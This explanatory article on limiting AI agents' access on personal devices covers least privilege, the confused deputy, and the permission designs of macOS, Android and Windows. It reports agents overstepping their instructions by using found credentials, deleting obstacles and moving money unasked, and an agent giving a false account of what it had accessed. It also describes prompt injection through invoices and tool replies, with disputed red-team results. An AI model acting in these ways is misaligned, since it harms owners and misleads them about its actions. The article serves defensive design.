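# Limiting what AI agents can do on personal devices: permissions, user presence and proximity

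## How agents get their authority on a personal device

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task by calling tools or operating apps for a user. The user states the task in ordinary language. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the model calls a tool, such as a mail search or a web browser, reads the result, and calls another until the task is complete. Such agents now run on personal computers. In spring 2026, the newsletter thezvi reported in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that Anthropic's model Claude could operate apps directly on macOS and Windows.

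A personal laptop or phone usually keeps its owner's messages, photographs, passwords and access to money behind a single login. An agent running on the device can use much of this, and the owner has few ways to grant it access to only a part. Limiting that access and requiring the owner's presence and consent are largely computer security problems, and the field had named the main difficulties well before language models existed.

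Suppose a woman receives a $240 invoice from her plumber as a PDF attached to an email. She is signed in to her mail and her bank in her laptop's browser, and she asks the AI agent on the laptop to pay the invoice. The task needs one message, one attachment and one payment, but a typical agent runs as an ordinary program in her session and can reach much more.

| | What the task needs | What the session can reach |
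|---|---|---|
| Mail | The plumber's message | The whole mailbox, and the power to send from it |
| Files | The attached invoice | Nearly every document in her account, tax returns included |
| Money | One payment of 240 dollars to one payee | Every balance, payee and transfer form on the bank's site |
| Credentials | The open bank login | Every other open login, and keys stored in files |
| Time | A few minutes | Until she signs out |

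She never decided to grant the right-hand column. It follows from the way personal computers assign access.

### Where the access comes from

Desktop operating systems attach most access rights to user accounts, so a program that the owner starts after logging in generally runs with the owner's rights. According to *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* (December 2025), agents generally inherit the user's full privileges, which people rarely share even with humans they trust. Separate accounts would limit what an agent could reach if owners used them, but Alpert (2025) points out in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that everyone does all their work under one account.

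An agent running in a user's session can also use the accounts the user is logged in to. When a user logs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, and any program that can control the browser can then act as that user. Command-line tools keep keys on disk so that users don't have to log in each time. Some products are designed to rely on these saved logins. According to *Auth for Agent Deployments*, the manual for Dify, a platform for AI applications, the agent never logs in but reuses the session on the machine where it runs, which gives it access to everything the signed-in identity can reach.

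The remaining route is the permission that an owner grants to an app. This route matters most on phones, where the system keeps apps apart more strictly. Desktop systems also require separate permission for a few things, such as recording the screen, but Alpert complains that an agent meant to take actions needs most of these permissions. The permissions are also broad. On a Mac, one setting called Full Disk Access opens nearly all the owner's files. Screen access is broad in a less obvious way, because an agent that looks at the screen to find the "Pay" button also captures whatever else is showing. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* mentions licence numbers, private messages and notifications.

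A signed-in session combines authentication and authorisation, two checks that security engineers keep separate. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of the person making a request, and authorisation as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds such grants, and is therefore the unit of accountability. The assistant on the laptop is usually not a separate principal. When it opens the bank's site, the bank correctly authenticates the customer who logged in that morning. The session cookie contains no information about whether she asked for this payment or whether a person or a program pressed the button, and the bank's records will probably show her as the payer either way. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* proposes making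 the agent a separate user of the device with its own permissions, partly for accountability.

### Least privilege and ambient authority

The table's right-hand column violates the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in the same paper. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that a program that goes wrong can then harm only what it can reach. They added that investigators also have fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the 1975 principles to agents and includes a time limit, under which an extra right lapses as soon as the action that needed it is over.

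Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the default to be no access, with the system listing what a program may have. Alpert would like to do the reverse and allow everything except her password manager, her bank and the places where her programming keys are stored. Desktops have no good way to express that rule, and it would be fragile if they did. An item left off a list of exceptions remains accessible, perhaps for years, without anyone noticing, whereas a missing permission makes the task fail, so the owner notices at once.

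The obstacle is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper's analogy is a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone who is allowed through. File access works this way on Unix, the family of systems that includes macOS. A program calls open() with a file's name and presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the file's permissions and the account the program runs under. The assistant opens the plumber's PDF with the same call that would open last year's tax return, and nothing in the call ties the access to the errand.

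This makes least privilege hard to apply even for an owner who wants it. Miller and colleagues argue that the principle needs fine divisions both among the things to protect and among the programs that use them. The access-list systems they examined assigned rights to whole user accounts, so a program run once to pay a bill and again to sort photographs would have the same rights both times. Operating systems have since added limits for each app, but seldom for each task.

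### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm with access that it properly holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers there gave a compiler, the program that translates source code, a licence to write to any file in its directory, SYSX, so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose BILL. The operating system found the compiler's licence valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

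Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. If the compiler refused all names in SYSX, it would block users with a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only BILL, somebody would have to change the compiler for every new sensitive file. The code was correct until the engineers added the licence. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the licence, with no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority.

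Hardy came to favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the output file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no such capability to give the compiler.

The laptop assistant is a deputy in the same position. Its authority to pay comes from the owner, but the account number comes from whoever wrote the invoice. Miller and colleagues trace the danger to this pattern, in which one party supplies the authorisation and another designates what it applies to. Paying a genuine invoice can involve the same pattern, because the owner may not know the plumber's account number and wants the assistant to read it from the PDF. If the plumber is already among her saved payees, she could in principle give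 the assistant the right to pay 240 dollars to that payee only, and Hardy's remedy would work well. It works poorly for a new payee because someone still has to establish that the number on the invoice is the plumber's.

### Prompt injection

Unlike the compiler, a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in something an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent program that queries a flight-search tool an attacker has compromised. A note field in the tool's reply contains an instruction to authorise a 500-dollar payment to the attacker's account. An agent with a payment tool and no further checks could comply. In the plumber's case, the same instruction could be hidden in the invoice as white text on a white page.

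The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has connected the attack with Hardy's story. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the centre's explanation that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Hardy's compiler could use two capabilities properly because a programmer knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, but the assistant receives the owner's request and the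 plumber's PDF in one stream of text.

An agent also cannot ignore everything it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The issue depends on a second one, so the agent summarises both, as the user would want. The researchers suggest that such a change of plan differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it takes the agent from its original task. An invoice that includes "please note our new bank details" is hard to judge by either test, because both honest tradespeople and fraudsters write that sentence.

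How often prompt injection still works is in dispute. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported on a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but he was not ready to. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported success in 60 to 80 per cent of runs against one of those models, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, though each sample had only five runs. The two results are compatible, because a test of 72 prepared scenarios, each run ten times, is good evidence about those scenarios but weaker evidence about an attacker who can devise new ones. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a guard which refuses improper access 99 per cent of the time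 still leaves attackers the remaining 1 per cent to exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre's advice to reduce the risk and the impact, and to avoid language models where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Reducing the impact mostly means applying least privilege.

### Why permissions for apps fit agents badly

App permissions on phones are already a working form of least privilege, but Christodorescu and colleagues explain why the approach fails for agents. An Android app generally has one purpose. Its developer knows that purpose, chooses permissions to match, and presents them to the user. A reviewer can then read the code and check, for example, that a torch app has no use for the address book. An agent's purpose is set only when the user types a request, and it may change with the next request. The model in effect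 composes a new program each time, so a reviewer has no fixed code to compare with the permissions.

In their worked example, a user asks the agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on GitLab or in the browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent now needs to read the discussion and no longer needs to write. The system could erase the agent's memory and derive a fresh policy from the new request, which is secure but loses useful context. If it keeps the memory, it has to derive new permissions from material that includes text written by strangers. The same problem arises with the plumber's invoice when the owner adds "and file it with the other house bills".

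Permissions also have to be set at some level of detail. An agent that works through the screen issues clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks would treat "Save draft" and "Send" the same way. A rule about whole apps is too broad, since permission to use the banking app covers the savings account as well as the 240-dollar payment. An owner could write finer terms in advance, for example in a signed mandate stating what the agent may do without asking, but a person or a program must still translate "pay the plumber" into those terms.

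### Four sources of harm

An agent with the owner's access can cause loss in several ways, and the defences against them differ. Anthropic's engineers gave a useful starting list in March 2026, attributing harmful agent actions to honest mistakes, overeager behaviour, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An agent errs when it roughly understands what the owner wants but does it incorrectly. For example, it might read 240.00 as 24,000 or pay an invoice that the owner settled last week. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. The losses can be large even without an attacker. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* cites a Google agent that inadvertently wiped a user's entire disk.

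Text can mislead an agent through prompt injection or through ordinary deception, such as a convincing forged invoice. The fault begins with the writer of the text, who needs no access to the laptop.

An agent may also exceed its instructions in order to finish a task. The blog gu-log (2026), summarising Anthropic's account, describes agents that find a credential and use it, or delete something they judged to be in the way. The assistant might find that the current account is short and move money out of savings, which the owner never mentioned. Anthropic has a separate category for a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own, and wrote that it did not then see this in practice. Controls on a personal device can treat both cases alike, because in each the agent goes beyond what the owner asked and the control has to block the action whatever the motive.

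The last source is hostile software or people outside the agent, who may use the agent or the signals its permissions depend on. A malicious program in the same session can send the agent its own request. Hardy noted that a user who runs a program gives it his authority, which is how Trojan horses work. A housemate at the unlocked laptop can type "pay this invoice" and attach a different one. Someone further away might fake the signals that show the owner is nearby.

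Least privilege helps with some of these problems more than others. If the assistant could access only one message and one attachment and make only one payment of at most 240 dollars, it could not take money from the savings account or overpay a hundredfold. It could still send 240 dollars to a forger whose account number appears on the invoice, because that payment is within its permissions. Narrowing the task also doesn't help the assistant tell the housemate's request from the owner's, since both arrive in the same form.

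## Limits set by the operating system on apps, folders and screens

An operating system can enforce a limit on an agent whether or not the agent respects it. Every request to open a file goes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can refuse it. Hostile text in an invoice may change which files the agent tries to open, but it doesn't change which ones the kernel allows. An instruction to the model, such as "never open my tax returns", protects less, because the model has to follow it every time, including just after reading the hostile text.

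What the kernel allows depends on where the manufacturer and the owner have set boundaries, which can be around apps, folders, accounts, whole programs or screens.

### Kinds of boundary

A per-app permission gives one app access to one kind of resource, such as the camera or the address book. The system stores the decision under the app's identity, so it applies to whatever the app does next. If an owner lets an AI assistant record the screen to pay a plumber, the assistant is still allowed to record the screen the following week.

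A per-folder grant does the same for files. If the owner gives the assistant access only to her invoices folder, it can read the plumber's invoice but not last year's tax return, which is stored elsewhere. This protection depends on her keeping such files in separate folders, and many Downloads folders contain both.

The separation between user accounts is a much older boundary. If the agent has its own account, ordinary file permissions keep it out of the owner's documents until she shares some of them. It also can't use her saved logins, because her browser keeps its cookies in her account. If the agent opens her bank's site, it reaches a login page. This removes most of the danger to her money, but she has to sign in for the agent or make the payment herself.

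A sandbox confines a program to a short list of resources, whichever account the program runs under. On a Mac, a sandboxed app gets its own folder, called a container, and the kernel blocks its access to most other files unless the user opens them with the app. Apple requires sandboxing for apps in its App Store, but developers who distribute their apps elsewhere can leave it out.

A virtual machine confines the agent more tightly by running it in a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to SecurityWeek, Meta has said that its agent Muse runs in a dedicated virtual machine, which also holds the user's data. This confines the commands that the agent runs, but it does not limit what a companion app copies from the owner's Mac into the virtual machine. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) points out that Muse's Mac app runs without a sandbox.

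Some owners give an agent its own computer. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that this practice helped cause a shortage of Mac minis in 2026. A spare machine keeps the agent away from less of the owner's data than it seems to if she signs in with her usual accounts, because her messages and cloud files then sync to it.

Finally, the operating system can draw an app on a virtual screen, a display that exists only in memory, and let the agent look and click only there. This keeps the owner's notifications and other windows out of the agent's screenshots and lets the owner keep using her own screen. It does not restrict the app itself, so a banking app still shows the agent every account it would show the owner.

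### How macOS guards private data

macOS adds a set of privacy rules to the file permissions it inherited from Unix. The part of the system that enforces them is called TCC, for Transparency, Consent and Control. Since version 10.15, apps have needed the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The list in The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) also includes other companies' cloud storage, removable drives and Time Machine backups.

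The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) distinguishes two ways an app can get past these rules, consent and intent. With consent, the app requests access to something, such as the camera, and macOS prompts the user to allow or deny it. With intent, the user picks a file in an Open window or drags it onto the app, and macOS treats that action as permission for that file.

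Access by intent comes close to the capability Hardy wanted for his compiler, because the user both names the file and grants access to it with one gesture. The owner can drag the invoice PDF into the assistant's window, and the assistant can read it without access to her mail or folders. But she may lose track of which files she has dragged in. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, a post about privacy changes in macOS 27, links to an earlier complaint that the settings screen doesn't show this kind of access.

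TCC also determines which app is responsible for a request. An agent often launches command-line tools, which have no entries of their own in the settings. macOS therefore traces the chain of programs back from the tool to the app that started it, as The Eclectic Light Company explains. An agent that runs inside Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, can thus use any access the owner gave Terminal, perhaps years earlier and for a different purpose.

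Full Disk Access turns off most of these protections for one app. Apple created it so that backup programs could work, according to Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*. A backup program has good reason to read everything, but the same setting would give that access to an assistant that pays invoices, which doesn't need it.

An app with Full Disk Access can read, change, delete or export documents, mail, messages and browsing history. Mynavi News' *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で* (2026), a Japanese report based partly on Apple's support pages, adds photographs and the data of other user accounts on the same Mac. Access to other accounts is less certain, because The Eclectic Light Company notes that Full Disk Access can't override ordinary file permissions. Bonnett (2026), in *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's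 Full Disk Access*, also includes any drives connected to the computer. People who sent the user messages lose some privacy too, without being asked.

Owners often grant Full Disk Access just to get an app working. The Eclectic Light Company says that when an app can't open a folder, the simplest fix is usually to add it to the Full Disk Access list, but warns that this habit leaves many apps with access they don't need. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* describes how developers could make this step easier before the recent changes. An app only had to try to read a protected file, and macOS would refuse, record the attempt and add the app to the list with its switch off. The developer could then send the user to that list and ask her to turn the switch on.

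macOS 27 closed some gaps before Apple turned to agents in particular. It moved the user's TCC database, the file that records her privacy decisions, to a protected location. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* welcomes the move because an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer edit those decisions. The system also began to protect the data folders of certain unsandboxed apps, which Apple had picked by hand. The result was patchy. Terminal could no longer open the profile folder of the Firefox browser, but the folder of MacPass, a password manager, stayed open. Readers of the post objected from the other side, since Firefox intends people to edit some of the files that macOS now blocked.

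macOS 27 now refuses an app access to the containers of another developer's apps without asking the user. Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* shows that such a refusal can be hard to notice, because the app still receives a valid-looking address for the folder and fails only when it tries to read it. The user can reverse the decision only by finding the right entry in the settings. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access by default, but this works best when the person affected can tell that access was refused.

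### The dispute over Muse

In September 2026 a journalist and Meta publicly disagreed about whether Meta's AI agent Muse had read his messages without permission. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., was trying Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he kept for testing such products. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Aten reported that he had been chatting with a podcast co-host in the Messages app about the new iPhone and his decision to keep last year's model. He said Muse then suggested the subject to him as an article and offered to research it.

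Aten said he had never given Muse access to his messages and that Full Disk Access was off. When he asked the agent how it knew, it replied that the Mac app read incoming notifications and that it had no access to his chat history. He then found that Muse was syncing the Messages database on the Mac and had reached row 187,462.

Meta denied that this could have happened without his consent, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. Andy Stone, a vice president of communications, said Muse can't read messages unless the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. David Singleton, another Meta executive, said that even a bug in the app couldn't bypass these protections, and that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

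Reece, an independent developer, then tested part of Meta's claim. He added code to his own Mac app, which like Muse has no sandbox, to try to read the Messages database on his machine. macOS blocked it. He then tried having his app control Terminal, in case Terminal had the access his app lacked, and macOS asked him to confirm. Reece thought Aten would have noticed that prompt.

Reece's test is good evidence that the barrier exists and that an ordinary app can't get past it by these two routes. It doesn't show how the switches were set on Aten's Mac mini. Reece was fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the database without permission, and he thought it would be very hard to work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Aten may have turned on a switch during set-up and forgotten about it. That would fit most of what both sides reported, but it is a guess.

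Even if Meta is right, the permission worked poorly. Aten tests such products for a living, yet he believed he had refused access that, by Meta's account, he must have granted. When he asked the agent, it gave him a false answer. A language model generates descriptions of its own access as it generates any other text, so an owner who wants to know what an agent has read needs a record kept by the operating system.

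### What macOS 27.3 changes

Apple responded on 2 October with a notice to developers, promising that users would be able to grant such access only "with very explicit user action" (Moren, 2026, *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*). Apple complained that some developers were exposing everything on users' systems without the users fully understanding this, and argued that the risk would grow as agents became more capable. Engadget observes that Apple named neither Meta nor Muse. The notice gave no date or details for the change.

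The details came on 16 November with the second test version of macOS 27.3. Apple had not released the finished version by early December, so some of what follows may still change. AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) reported on 1 December that the finished version was due later that month.

The largest change concerns apps that control other apps. macOS 27 had replaced the older Accessibility setting with one called Device Control and Data Access, which confused administrators in the forum thread *new popups to manage macos 27 beta 5* (2026). An app with this access could read and send email, edit contacts and photographs, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and operate other apps, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*.

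Version 27.3 splits this setting by purpose. Accessibility is again a permission for assistive technology, such as tools that read the screen aloud or replace the mouse. Agents and other automation tools get a separate permission, called System & App Protection Override, which lets the owner choose the apps they may control. She could allow Mail but not Messages, for example. Mynavi News explains that for each app she allows, she can have macOS ask her every time or allow control permanently.

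Similarly, an owner can now give some apps that request Full Disk Access only particular protected folders, and the usual protections still apply to the others. For instance, a tool that searches one folder needs access only to that folder. It is less clear whether an owner can share only her message history this way. IBTimes UK reported this doubt about the first test version, in which the folder mechanism was unfinished.

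An owner who still wants to grant an app Full Disk Access first sees a warning. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* quotes the warning: "Your Mac will not be able to protect your data from" the app in question. She then has to review a list of what the app will be able to do, including seeing hidden and recently deleted photographs and browsing as her. Browsing as her presumably means using the saved logins in her browser's files, and if so, Full Disk Access endangers her bank account as well as her documents.

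macOS 27.3 also puts an indicator in the menu bar while one app controls another through the new permission. Early testers disliked it. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* reports their complaint that they can't dismiss it, even for tools they trust, such as the ones that arrange windows. Their annoyance points to a real weakness. If a window tool keeps the indicator lit all day, the owner may have stopped looking at it by the time an agent starts to operate her mail.

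All of this applies only to new requests. An agent that already has Full Disk Access keeps it, and its owner sees no new warning unless she reviews the list in the Privacy & Security settings. The update therefore does the least for people who had already given their agents the most access. Apple had a practical reason to leave old grants in place, since cancelling them would have broken backups and other tools without notice. It has also promised special rights, called entitlements, so that new installations of backup and assistive apps can work as before.

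In the third test version, Apple removed hidden settings that had let testers turn off some of the new protections, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*. Apple also made it slightly easier to grant Full Disk Access, because the button for adding an app now shows the apps that have recently asked for it.

Suppose the owner in the plumber example installs her assistant afresh on macOS 27.3. She gives it access to one folder, "House bills", and lets it control Mail and her browser. The assistant can no longer read her tax returns, which is a large improvement. But she can only allow or refuse control of an entire app. Permission to control Mail covers every message in it and the ability to send more. Permission to control the browser covers her bank and every other site where she is signed in. macOS can't distinguish a payment of 240 dollars from one of 24,000, since both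 are actions in an app that the assistant may use. Unless she chose to have macOS ask each time, the assistant will still have all this access when the plumber's next invoice arrives.

### Android 17

Android separates apps more strictly. It runs each app under its own system account, so one app can't open another's private files. Even the broad "All files access" permission covers only shared storage, such as downloads and photographs. An agent on an Android phone therefore has to get other apps to do things for it or operate them through their screens.

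AppFunctions supports the first approach. An app's developer publishes specific actions, such as creating a note, and an agent calls them with named inputs. The calling app needs a restricted permission, which an ordinary app can't get just by asking the user. Android 17 also checks the caller against an allowlist. Every Android app carries a certificate identifying its developer's signing key, and the caller's certificate must match the one on the list, so a malicious app can't pass the check by copying a trusted agent's name.

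This arrangement determines which agents may call an app, and the app's developer decides what they may ask for. For example, a bank could publish a function that pays a stated amount to a saved payee. The assistant could then pay the plumber without seeing the savings account or the transfer form, and the bank's app could check the amount and payee it receives. But the bank has to write that function, and a cautious bank may prefer not to publish any function that moves money.

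When no suitable function exists, Google's Gemini can operate an app directly. Google introduced this automation with food delivery and ride-hailing apps. The app runs on a virtual screen, so the owner can use the phone for something else while Gemini taps through the steps. She can watch or take over, and the automation stops before checkout so that she places the order herself.

If the stop before checkout applied to the invoice, the assistant would fill in the payee and the amount, and the owner would press "Pay". She might notice two extra zeros, but she would be much less likely to notice that the account number was a forger's.

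Android 17 also has an agent dashboard where the owner can see what agents have been doing. Such a record is relevant to the question that Aten and Meta couldn't settle, but its usefulness depends on how much detail it stores. An entry showing that an agent used the banking app on Tuesday would help less than one that also gave the payee and the amount.

### Windows

Microsoft's design makes the agent a separate user of the device, as *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* proposes. The company began testing it in preview versions of Windows 11 in late 2025, as an experimental feature that was off by default and could be turned on only by an administrator. The details here are from the preview.

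Each agent ran under its own Windows account, so Windows could apply its ordinary account permissions to the agent and distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's in its logs. The agent worked in an agent workspace, a second desktop session that ran alongside the owner's, so it could open apps and click without taking over the owner's mouse.

Control over file access was much coarser. An agent could request access to six standard folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft later let owners choose, for each agent, whether to always allow this access, be asked each time or refuse it. But the choice applied to all six folders together, so an owner who let an agent read an invoice in Downloads also gave it access to the tax returns in Documents.

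The separate account gives her money more protection, since the assistant doesn't start out signed in to her bank. If she signs in for it inside the workspace, she loses most of that protection, because the assistant then has access to every payee and transfer form in a live bank session. If she doesn't, the assistant can read the invoice and prepare the details, and she can make the payment from her own desktop. This is less convenient but much safer.

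### The three systems compared

| | macOS 27.3 (test version) | Android 17 | Windows agent workspace (preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the principal? | The app, along with the tools it launches | The agent's app, which the system recognises by its signing certificate | The agent, under its own account |
| How fine is the grant? | Chosen apps and folders, or nearly everything | One published function, or one app on a virtual screen | Six standard folders as a set |
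| When does it lapse? | After each use if the owner chose to be asked, otherwise when she removes it | The automated session ends with the task, but the agent's standing permission remains | After each use if the owner chose to be asked, otherwise when she removes it |
| Can the user see it in use? | A menu-bar indicator while one app controls another | A view of the task as it runs, and a dashboard | A separate desktop that she can watch |

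Of the three systems, Windows shows most clearly who acted, but only on the device itself. On all three, when the assistant uses the owner's signed-in session to reach a bank, its actions still look to the bank like the customer's own.

AppFunctions can grant the narrowest permissions, because a function can represent a single kind of payment, but it depends on the work of thousands of app developers. The controls in macOS 27.3 are cruder, but they cover existing apps, and Apple has told developers that its programming interfaces stay the same.

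Expiry is the weakest point in all three systems. Android's automated session is closest to the time limit that Zhang and colleagues proposed, since the virtual screen has no purpose once the task is finished. Asking the user every time has a similar effect on a Mac or a Windows PC, but it requires many more prompts, which people don't always read carefully.

Some kinds of access are also more visible to the user than others. The macOS indicator lights up when the assistant operates Mail, but the reports on the test versions describe no equivalent for an app that reads files it has permission to read. The Muse dispute concerned this second kind of access.

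### The case for broad access

Many people give agents broad access because it makes them more useful. An owner often asks an agent to find something because she doesn't know where it is. The receipt for a boiler might be in her mail, in Downloads, in a photograph or in a message from the fitter, and an agent with access to the whole disk can look in all of these places. Muse's suggestion was unwelcome to Aten, but some people want an assistant that notices a good idea in a conversation nobody pointed it to, as Muse did. Google's Gemini app for the Mac has a full-access option for users who want that kind of reach.

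The owner also has to put effort into choosing folders and apps, because she must predict what a task will need. If she predicts wrongly, the agent stops and asks, perhaps while she is out. The testers who complained about the menu-bar indicator and the readers who wanted to edit their Firefox files both objected to the system getting in their way when they knew what they were doing.

Still, agents could do many everyday tasks under narrower limits. Bonnett names two chores that draw people to agents: clearing out the Downloads folder, which requires access to one folder, and finding receipts in an inbox, which requires access to one app. Paying the plumber requires one file and one website. Under macOS 27.3, an owner could allow any of these tasks without giving the agent access to the rest of her disk, and she could add the Photos app when she needs to find the boiler receipt.

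The narrower grant limits the agent most in open-ended searches and unprompted suggestions, which depend on reading things the owner didn't select. An owner who wants these features can grant broader access and reduce the risk in other ways, for instance by letting the agent read widely but giving it no way to send data out or spend money. Full Disk Access doesn't offer that combination, because it bundles reading with changing, deleting and exporting.

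Even well-chosen limits only partly protect the plumber's invoice. Security researchers caution that the new Mac controls don't prevent prompt injection, according to IBTimes Australia. The operating system records only that the assistant may use the browser. To refuse a payment to a stranger, some part of the system would also need a record that the task was to pay the plumber 240 dollars.

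## Permissions derived from the task

Task scope is the smallest set of permissions an agent needs to do the task the user requested. For the plumber's invoice, it covers one message, one attachment and one payment. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes that each request has a minimal set of actions that fulfils it, and counts any action outside that set as privilege escalation. The set includes the details of each action, so a payment to the wrong account is privilege escalation even when the agent is allowed to make payments. The paper acknowledges that this set is usually not known in advance.

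A working system has to estimate the task scope, and the estimate can be no more precise than the available permissions. If a bank offers only a single permission to make payments, the task scope for paying a plumber's invoice includes payments to anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which a system can narrow access: which tools the agent has, whether the current step may use a tool, the recipient and amount in a call, how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority a helper agent inherits. For the plumber's invoice, the limits on recipient and amount matter most.

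A fixed permission can't be limited to what a task needs, because the owner grants it before she has specified the task, such as whom to pay and how much. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions based on job role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so software can work out the permissions when the task arrives. Even a very capable agent can't misuse a credential that the software withholds.

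Agents do not reliably restrain themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases.

### Judging an action by its context

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, helps explain what a fixed grant leaves out. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, given the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which the sender passes it on.

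Suppose the plumber's email gives the dates when the owner's house will be empty for the work. The owner might ask the assistant to forward the dates to a neighbour who has a key. If the assistant instead sends them to a stranger who requested them by email, the information and its subject are the same, but the recipient is wrong and the owner didn't ask the assistant to send anything. A permission to read and send mail allows both messages.

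Researchers have extended the idea from information to actions. Deleting the same file can be safe if the user has named it and dangerous if she hasn't, so a rule about deletion needs to depend on what she asked for.

### Choosing the narrowest permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for agents that use online services such as Gmail. These services already divide access under OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's account without their password. Each OAuth permission, or scope, allows a list of methods, such as reading or deleting a message.

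MiniScope first collects these lists from public documentation and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. A scope goes above another if it allows everything the other allows and more. The names don't reliably show this order. In Outlook, for example, Mail.ReadWrite doesn't allow everything that Mail.Read does, although its name suggests it would.

When the user makes a request, the agent drafts a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where the cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. This is an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Each scope v has a variable x(v), which is 1 if the system selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't:

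- Minimise the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes.
- For every planned call, the sum of x(v) over the scopes that cover the call must be at least 1.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately, though simpler, can grant more access than necessary, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods can be reached through more than one scope. Suppose one scope allows the first call and two other methods, and another allows the second call and three others. Together they allow seven different methods, while a single scope that covers both calls and three other methods would allow only five.

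MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scopes she hasn't already granted. It keeps her real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it. For a later request in the same session, it keeps the existing grants and finds the smallest addition that covers the new request. This avoids erasing the agent's memory, but permissions granted for the session accumulate until the session ends.

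The evaluation used ten real applications and requests written by a language model. Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that received the same plans and lists of scopes. Commercial models from 2025 found the smallest set in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and open models did so in 20 to 34 per cent. On average, the models' choices allowed 1.03 to 2.19 times as many methods as the solver's, depending on the model and the type of task.

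MiniScope added 1 to 6 per cent to running time. For tasks across several applications, it raised the time from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds. Having a language model choose the scopes instead raised it to 20.5 seconds and cost about six cents more per request. In a check of commercial products, MiniScope also found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when its advertised functions needed 32. The unneeded methods included ones for changing and deleting mail.

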